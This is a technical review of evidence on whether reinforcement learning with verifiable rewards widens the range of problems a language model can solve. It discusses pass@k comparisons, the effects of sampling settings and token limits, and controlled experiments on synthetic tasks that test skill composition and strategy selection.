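A model that gives many different answers has more chances to be lucky, even though real models do not guess evenly. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave an average of 18.2 different answers to each problem over 256 tries before GRPO and about four after it. Some problems that a trained model "loses" at large $k$ may be ones that the starting model solved only by luck.

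Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to see whether correct answers came from luck. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they removed 12 questions that the base model could sometimes guess without working them out. Among the hardest of the rest, they found sound solutions to five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. These samples are small, but they make luck an unlikely explanation for most of the base model's successes. The programming results are further evidence against luck, because code that passes a set of tests is very hard to write by accident.

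Another remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer, as Wen and colleagues do with CoT-Pass@k, but the scores are only as reliable as the judge grading the reasoning.

### Prompts, temperatures and token limits

Extra tries do not make up for a poor test set-up. In *Steepest Paths First*, training appeared to considerably widen the range of problems a model could solve when the starting model was given a template that suppressed its usual thinking. When the starting model could think in its native format, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, training still raised ordinary accuracy by 7.2 points but did not widen the overall range. The apparent expansion had come from removing the template's effect on the model's thinking.

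Temperature matters because it controls how much the tries differ. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that a trained Qwen3-4B solved 58.3% of 120 AIME problems within 256 tries at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. A hybrid that used the trained model's preferred token wherever the trained and base models disagreed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else, solved 67.5%. The trained model's low variety evidently lowered its score at large $k$. But lost variety may not fully explain why a base model overtakes a trained one as the number of tries grows. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its choices were as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still fell behind.

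The token limit can determine whether the starting model overtakes the trained one when both get many tries. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems with three limits. At 8,000 tokens, the trained model stayed ahead through 64 tries, but the limit cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and 12% of the trained model's. At 16,000, the starting model overtook the trained one by a margin that chance could explain. At 32,000, it clearly overtook the trained model.

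A trained model can also appear to have gained new ability because a tight length limit cuts off the base model's answers or the base model never stops writing. Yang found that a SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B led its base model by 26 points with one try and by 38 points with 128 tries. New ability should produce a lead that grows with the number of tries, but the base model had failed to finish 78% of its answers.

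### Does longer training widen the range?

Most of the trained models in these comparisons had only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that this was too little. It reports that DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, after more than 2,000 steps of training on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, beat its starting model across a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks that the starting model failed at every attempt. *AuXSpec* (2026), citing this work, notes that the range of problems the model could solve widened most where the starting model was weak.

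Yang put ProRL through a stricter test on competition mathematics. Yang assembled 1,060 problems, removed any overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, allowed about 32,000 tokens, and sampled 128 answers from each model. Separate error bars at each $k$ cannot establish a crossing, because neighbouring points on a curve reuse the same answers. Yang therefore drew one confidence band around the whole difference between the two curves, and accepted a crossing only if the band lay entirely above zero at some $k$ and entirely below it at a larger one. The leads are in percentage points:

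| Trained model | Lead at 1 try | Lead at 128 tries | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes, starting between 11 and 61 tries |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes, starting between 12 and 63 tries |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Prolonged training did not widen ProRL's overall range on these problems. This is compatible with its developers' results, because the starting model was already strong in mathematics and they reported the largest expansion where it was weak. The two 7-billion-parameter models show that the curves do not always cross. When Yang rechecked the four SimpleRL-Zoo pairs that Yue and colleagues had used, the curves visibly crossed in all four. Only one pair passed the test, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of pairs examined.

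Sampling more answers to the same problems would not help much. For one pair, Yang estimated that a test with 4,000 problems and 128 answers to each would detect a real loss 88% of the time under a strict threshold. Using the same total number of answers on 1,000 problems would detect it 49% of the time.

### A few problems lost for good

The overall loss combines large gains on some problems with large losses on others. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Such splits explain why average accuracy on hard problems can rise while pass@k falls. At large $k$, extra successes on a problem the model already solves many times add nothing to pass@k, but a problem it no longer solves lowers pass@k by that problem's full share.

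ProRL never solved 33 of the 1,060 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and the net loss implies that it solved about 11 that the starting model had missed. Some problems in both groups must be there by chance. But in an earlier set of 22 lost problems, 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 tries each. The answers were nearly all complete and boxed, and more than half repeated the same wrong result.

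One lost problem asks for a probability whose correct value is 179/250. The trained model found the key step, that some corner regions overlap, but then dropped it and returned to 89/125 in 125 of 128 answers. When given the start of a correct solution to each of nine lost problems, the model reached the right answer 0.7% of the time with the first 512 tokens and 17% of the time with the first 4,096. On these few problems, training had made it hard for the model to abandon a wrong line of reasoning.

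Yang also trained new models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and sampled up to 4,096 answers to each of 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained by GRPO for 100 steps fell behind the base model at around 200 tries. At 4,096 tries they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, though chance could explain any one of these gaps. A version trained to imitate 1,405 written solutions gained only about half as much as the GRPO versions at one try, but it solved more problems than the base model at every number of tries, including 24 more at 4,096.

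There are also clear cases where reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve. In *AuXSpec*, a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for programs, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Within 256 tries, the reinforcement-trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and failed on only one that the starting model solved. Chance would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so the imbalance is good evidence that the range widened. However, the model is more than three times the size of the largest models counted as small here, and the task is unlike competition mathematics.

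### The invisible leash

*The Invisible Leash*, a theoretical paper from 2025, argues that RLVR can only redistribute probability among answers that the base model already gives. The reasoning follows from the average training update for one question:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The update weights each possible answer $y$ by its probability $\pi(y)$, so an answer with zero probability contributes nothing, however high its reward would be.

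A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so there is almost no problem that the starting model literally cannot solve if given unlimited tries. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper called this sense of "can be sampled" trivial, and added that getting a model to solve in one try what it could previously solve only with an extremely high number of tries, $k$, would itself be a considerable achievement.

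Sampling settings can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. With top-p at 0.95, the value in most of these studies, the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler can't choose any other token at that point. A solution can therefore be "outside the support" of a model at one setting and inside the same model's support at another.

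In a real training run, a rare correct answer matters only if it appears among the answers sampled. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems per step, so over 450 steps they drew about 230 answers to each of their 2,000 problems. If the starting model's success rate on a problem stayed at one in 100, the chance of drawing at least one correct answer would be about 90%. At one in 10,000, it would be about 2%.

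But training on one problem also changes the model's success rates on others. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why training can hurt performance on hard problems, but the same effect could also improve it. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate on a hard one from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the model could then find the answer often enough for training to reinforce it. The starting model's success rates therefore limit what a single update can reward directly, but not what the model can learn over a long run. Researchers have tested this with synthetic tasks designed to be beyond the starting model's ability.

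### Naming the number of tries

Since zero probability is the wrong standard, an experimenter has to choose a threshold. Kim and colleagues suggest a success rate somewhere between one in 100 and one in 1,000, below which a problem counts as out of reach. The number of tries limits how low a threshold a test can support. If a model fails all $n$ tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. That is 1.2% after 256 failures, 0.3% after 1,024 and 0.07% after 4,096.

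Results from a few tries can't be extrapolated to many. As Yang points out, a problem the model solves once in 1,000 tries and one it solves once in 100,000 will both usually show no successes in 256 tries. With 4,096 tries, the model would have a 98% chance of solving the first at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second.

A claim of acquisition should therefore be as specific as "the starting model failed all 1,024 tries at this problem, and the trained model solves it 30% of the time". It should also state the prompt, temperature, top-p and token limit, which should suit the starting model. The trained model's success rate matters because a rarely solved problem can appear newly solved by chance. Suppose a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time and training changes nothing. If the starting and trained models each get 256 tries, there is a 20% chance that the starting model never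 solves it and the trained model solves it at least once. On a long test, many such problems would appear newly solved, so the experimenter has to test both models on them again before counting any as new.

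## Has training been shown to build a method the starting model lacked?

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new method comes from invented tasks, because researchers can control what the model practises beforehand and write a program that checks each step of its solution. With ordinary mathematics, they rarely know everything in a model's original training data, and a program usually can't check every line of a written solution. On invented tasks, small models have learned to solve problems in ways that their starting models practically never produced. How much we can conclude about reasoning from these results depends on what made the problems hard.

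### A grammar for shrinking words

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on strings of letters. For example, if one rule expands c into ae and another expands a into bc, applying them in reverse reduces bae to a single letter in two steps, first to bc and then to a. The paper's grammar has 20 letters, each with one to three possible expansions.

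The model writes each step on its own line, giving the word before the change, the rule and the word after. Its dimensions imply about 38 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the smallest models covered so far. It was first trained on random chains of expansions and contractions that applied one rule at a time, with no goal.

For reinforcement learning, a program picked a target letter, expanded it several times, and gave the model the resulting word and the target. The model earned a point if its lines were readable, each began where the last one ended, and the final word was the target. It had 256 tokens to do this.

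Because the rules are known, a program can sort every contraction into one of four classes:

- A primitive step applies one rule, such as bae to bc.
- A macro collapses several successive steps into one, such as bae straight to a.
- A parallel step applies separate rules at once, such as aebc to ca.
- A spurious step breaks the rules, such as bae to e.

The original training text contained only primitive steps. A solution made of primitive steps fits within 256 tokens only for the easiest problems, so the model has to find a shorter valid solution to the others.

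The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, despite 1,024 tries at each. After 32,768 failures, its average success rate on these problems was probably below one in 10,000. After GRPO, the model solved some of them within 16 tries. During training, the model could choose only among its five most probable tokens at each point. If the tests used the same setting, some solutions were impossible for the pretrained model however often it tried, which slightly weakens the comparison.

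The model first became more reliable at primitive steps, and only later began to combine them into macros. Macros overtook primitive steps at around iteration 12,500. The number of training steps doesn't translate directly between a model this small and one with billions of parameters, but many of the runs described earlier stopped after a few hundred training steps, which could have been too early to see a change this slow.

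GRPO can only reinforce what the model writes, so the first macros must have appeared by chance. A problem slightly over the limit may need just one macro, which makes it a likely place for an accidental one to earn a reward. Once macros became common on such problems, the model would have been able to solve problems that needed several.

### Why copying successes was not enough

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers to the same problems, keeps those that earn the reward, and trains the model to imitate them. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning improved early and then levelled off. It produced many non-primitive steps, but most were spurious.

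The reward partly explains this, because it never checked whether the steps were valid. A model could earn the point with a single false line that jumped from the starting word to the target. Rejection fine-tuning copies everything in a successful answer, including any false steps. GRPO also learns from the failures. Suppose a group of $G$ answers contains $n$ successes, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Whether GRPO encourages or discourages that step depends on the sign of

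$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of four answers in a group succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. The step's share among successes minus its share among failures is 1/2 − 2/2, or −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, half of which contain the step, so the model learns to imitate it. With unlimited samples and tiny updates, the two methods would at first push the model in the same direction, which fits the strong early results of rejection fine-tuning.

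### What the original training had to supply

The researchers then varied the original training text. At each step, the program that generated the text chose among the valid moves, with contractions weighted by $\rho$. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, the chance of the contraction was 1/4 with $\rho = 1$ and 4/7 with $\rho = 4$. A higher $\rho$ produced text with more contractions and longer unbroken runs of them.

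Models pretrained with a low $\rho$ never reliably developed macros or parallel steps. With a higher $\rho$, both appeared earlier and more often. To test whether the number of contractions mattered or how many came in a row, Abdulsalam and colleagues made a control text with about as many contractions as the text for $\rho = 2$, but with fewer in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the model trained with $\rho = 1$.

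The runs were therefore what mattered, which makes sense because a macro is such a run with the middle left out. The researchers conclude that the original training supplied weak ingredients and that reinforcement learning built them into procedures. That reading is fair, but it also shows how close the new procedures are to the old ones.

### Shortcuts in logic circuits

In the grammar, each macro is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised the useful ones. A second experiment tested this by having Qwen3-4B simplify circuits made of logic gates, which combine true and false values. For example, "B or B, but not both" is always false, so combining it with A in the same way leaves just A. A primitive solution removes the two gates on separate lines, while a macro removes both at once.

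Each type of gate had a meaningless name. Fine-tuning first taught the model what the gates did and how to remove them one at a time, but showed it none of the macros that the researchers later analysed. GRPO then rewarded the model for its final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits for which a primitive solution fit within the limit, but few of those that needed a shorter solution, even in 1,024 tries.

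After GRPO, the model solved 27 of 40 circuits within 16 tries when it had to save one line, 20 of 40 when it had to save two, 6 of 40 for three and 4 of 40 for four. A program checked every step, and all 57 solutions used at least one valid macro. Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have been repeating stored strings. The table shows how often the trained model used four shortcuts correctly where they applied. Here ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

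| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO? | Circuits with correct use |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The fine-tuned model used none of the four shortcuts. The third is the best evidence of a general operation, because neither fine-tuning nor GRPO required it. But it closely resembles the first two, since all three remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it, so the transfer was narrow.

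Qwen3-4B's earlier training surely included logic, and the model may have recognised the gates despite their new names. If so, GRPO would have restored access to algebra the model had already learned. The shortcut in the fourth row is a standard textbook law, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Fine-tuning on one-gate steps may also have suppressed shortcuts that the original Qwen3-4B would have taken, and the 1,024 tries tested only the fine-tuned version.

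### A shortcut is also a shorter answer

In both experiments, a problem was hard because its primitive solution was too long for the token limit. Training added the skill of compression, which shortens the solution. Earlier comparisons at several token limits showed how much a single tight limit can exaggerate a gain, and the gains in these experiments may be exaggerated in the same way.

The fine-tuned model almost never failed on circuits when a primitive solution fit within the 128-token limit. The next group of circuits needed only one more line, so with 256 tokens the model would probably solve most of them one gate at a time. If so, GRPO taught the model a new way to solve these circuits without making any of them solvable for the first time.

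The result for the grammar is harder to predict. Its original training chains took random steps, so the pretrained model might fail to reach a distant target even with unlimited space. If it still failed with a limit of, say, 1,024 tokens, reinforcement learning would have taught it to work towards a goal as well as to compress. If it caught up with the reinforcement-trained model, the gain would be in efficiency. A rerun could also show whether the reinforcement-trained model keeps using macros when it no longer needs them, and whether they help on problems too long for the larger limit.

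Even so, these shortcuts are better evidence of a new method than shorter text alone. A model can write less by dropping repetition or skipping a check, as some of the models trained for concise answers may have done. To use a macro, the model must work out in one line a result that used to take it several. This is easy to get wrong, as the many spurious steps from rejection fine-tuning show. In the circuits, the shortcuts were valid, worked with new variables and extended to a related case. At 1,024 tries and 128 tokens, they meet the definition of acquisition used here, but as new methods for problems that the starting model could probably solve with more space.

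### Combining functions the model already knows

An experiment with a generous token limit avoids much of this difficulty. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 functions that change strings of letters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One removes vowels and another doubles every character. Applied in that order, they turn "tihess" into "thss" and then "tthhssss". The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16".

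In the first stage, the model saw each function's definition and wrote worked predictions of its output. The researchers kept the correct predictions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples, so that it had to remember what each name meant. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. It practised on some of the functions, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others. A problem's level is the number of nested functions it contains. The model had up to 8,192 tokens to answer.

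Practice on single functions (Level 1) raised accuracy on them to about 90%. A model that could chain functions at that rate would score about 81% on pairs (0.9 × 0.9), but this one stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Reinforcement learning on pairs (Level 2) also improved accuracy on longer chains, from 5% to around 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, although the model had never practised on chains of more than two functions. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% at Level 2 and never passed 2.6% at Level 3.

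On deep problems (Level 5), a model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one try per problem and by about 25 points with 1,024. On easy levels, the starting model caught up when given more tries, as it did in most of the mathematics tests. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new abilities because their starting models could already solve most of the test problems, so there was little need for new ones.

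Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much larger model, also classified the answers at Level 3. Before the second stage, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting completely, and over a third misunderstood it. After training on pairs, none ignored it. The trained model was right 28.1% of the time, and most of its failures were mistakes in working out a single function.

This is strong evidence that the model changed how it approached these problems, but the starting model may have been artificially weak. Llama's pretraining data included a great deal of code, with many examples of nested functions. The model was then fine-tuned twice on examples with only one function each, which could have taught it to answer every question as if it contained just one. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions may have partly reversed that effect. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that it is hard to separate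 new composition from patterns that a large pretrained model already supports. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

Transfer to another task makes it less likely that training only changed a model's habits, but doesn't rule that out. Yuan and colleagues gave some models basic practice at Countdown, the number game from *TinyZero*, before reinforcement learning on strings. On Countdown problems with three numbers, a model with no reinforcement learning scored about 17%, one trained on single string functions about 20%, and one that also trained on pairs 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no basic practice at Countdown failed completely. Some of what the models learned about combining steps carried over to Countdown, though part of this may be a tendency to keep working after the first step.

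The structure of solutions can help us separate composition from persistence. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models trained by reinforcement learning succeeded with more numbers than they had practised on and with tree shapes they had not seen, which suggests that they were reusing parts. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on deep trees that leaned to the right. If longer answers fully explained the models' success, trees of the same depth should have been about equally hard.

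### Choosing a method and getting better at it

Two other controlled studies attribute much of the gain to better use of methods the model already had. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, where counting returns to 0 after 10. The numbers had new names in every problem. The model had to find either the result of a series of operations or, given the result, the starting number.

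Fine-tuning taught the model to work forwards, to work backwards or to use either at random, on problems with two to five steps. Forwards is the natural method for finding a result, and backwards for finding the start. GRPO then trained each version on problems with either two to five or six to nine steps. These are the accuracies on problems with six to nine steps, in percentages:

| Methods taught | Problem asks for | Before GRPO | After GRPO, 2–5 steps | After GRPO, 6–9 steps |
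|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | result | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forwards | start | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backwards | result | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backwards | start | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | result | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | start | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

A model that knew only one of the two methods never discovered the other. Its accuracy on problems that its method did not suit stayed close to the 9% expected from guessing. A model that knew both learned within about 40 training steps which one to use for each kind of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this "strategy selection". Each method also became more reliable, but more slowly, and only when the training problems were harder than those used in fine-tuning. They call this "strategy improvement".

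They describe selection as the larger driver, but the table supports more than one estimate of its share of the gain. Overall accuracy for the model with both methods rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. If it had always chosen the right method but used each no better than the single-method models did before GRPO, it would have scored about 70%. If it had used each method as well as they did after GRPO but still chosen at random, it would have scored about 55%. Selection therefore accounts for roughly half of the gain if counted first and more than four-fifths if counted last, because better selection raises accuracy more when the model also uses each method better.

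Neither change adds a method, but both can produce large gains. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) covered tasks that included Countdown, long sums and competition problems. Training shifted answers towards the reasoning patterns that succeeded most often, but sometimes barely changed each pattern's success rate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B similarly shifted towards using Python more often after training on random rewards.

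Their theory also suggests why a rare but better method can spread slowly. Training favours any pattern that succeeds more often than the model's current average, and it acts more strongly on patterns the model uses often. A common, fairly good pattern can therefore grow first and hold back a rare, excellent one. This might be one reason macros took so long to overtake primitive steps in the grammar.

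The evidence from mathematics is weaker than the theory. Chen and colleagues compared a SimpleRL-Zoo model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the SimpleRL-Zoo model was trained from the base model, so Alibaba's instruction tuning could explain some of the differences. A language model also defined most of the patterns. To measure a pattern's success rate, the researchers gave both models the beginning of an answer and had them finish it, so they couldn't measure any improvement in how a model begins.

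The two sets of results on composition conflict. Krishnamurthy and colleagues joined several short problems so that each needed the previous answer. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well when fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. Yuan and colleagues needed no such examples, but their reinforcement learning began with two-part chains, some of which the model could already solve. Krishnamurthy's smaller Qwen model began with chains of at least three parts. If it almost never completed a chain, GRPO had little to reinforce except lucky guesses. Starting its reinforcement learning with two-part chains would test this explanation.

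### From invented tasks to mathematics

Studies with more realistic problems support parts of this account. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined the skills. This matches the failure of single-function practice in the string experiment. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single skills might not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improved the single skills.

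*Composition-RL* (2026) rewarded combination directly by joining two mathematics problems so that the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4%. Scores on standard tests also rose. *Composition-RL* suggests that the models may have acquired new skills, but it also offers an explanation that doesn't require new skills. A model can hardly solve the second problem without solving the first, so rewarding the final answer also checks an intermediate step.

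New methods are harder to acquire, and harder to detect, in ordinary mathematics than in the invented tasks. A grammar or a set of functions provides a series of problems built from the same parts, each slightly harder than the last, but a competition problem may depend on an idea that appears in none of the easier ones. The models' training data also includes many complete solutions, so a combination that looks new may have appeared there. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may not capture real reasoning, where skills are harder to tell apart. Their explanation for the earlier negative results could still be right, but ProRL's long training did not widen the overall range of competition mathematics problems the model could solve, even though the starting model left some unsolved.

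Combining familiar parts is also easier than finding a different kind of solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate moving objects. Success on the training problems jumped near step 200, and the model could then handle harder versions and combine skills it had learned separately. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively different motion, such as special repeating paths. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on mathematics problems that needed a new strategy also stayed near zero in most settings.
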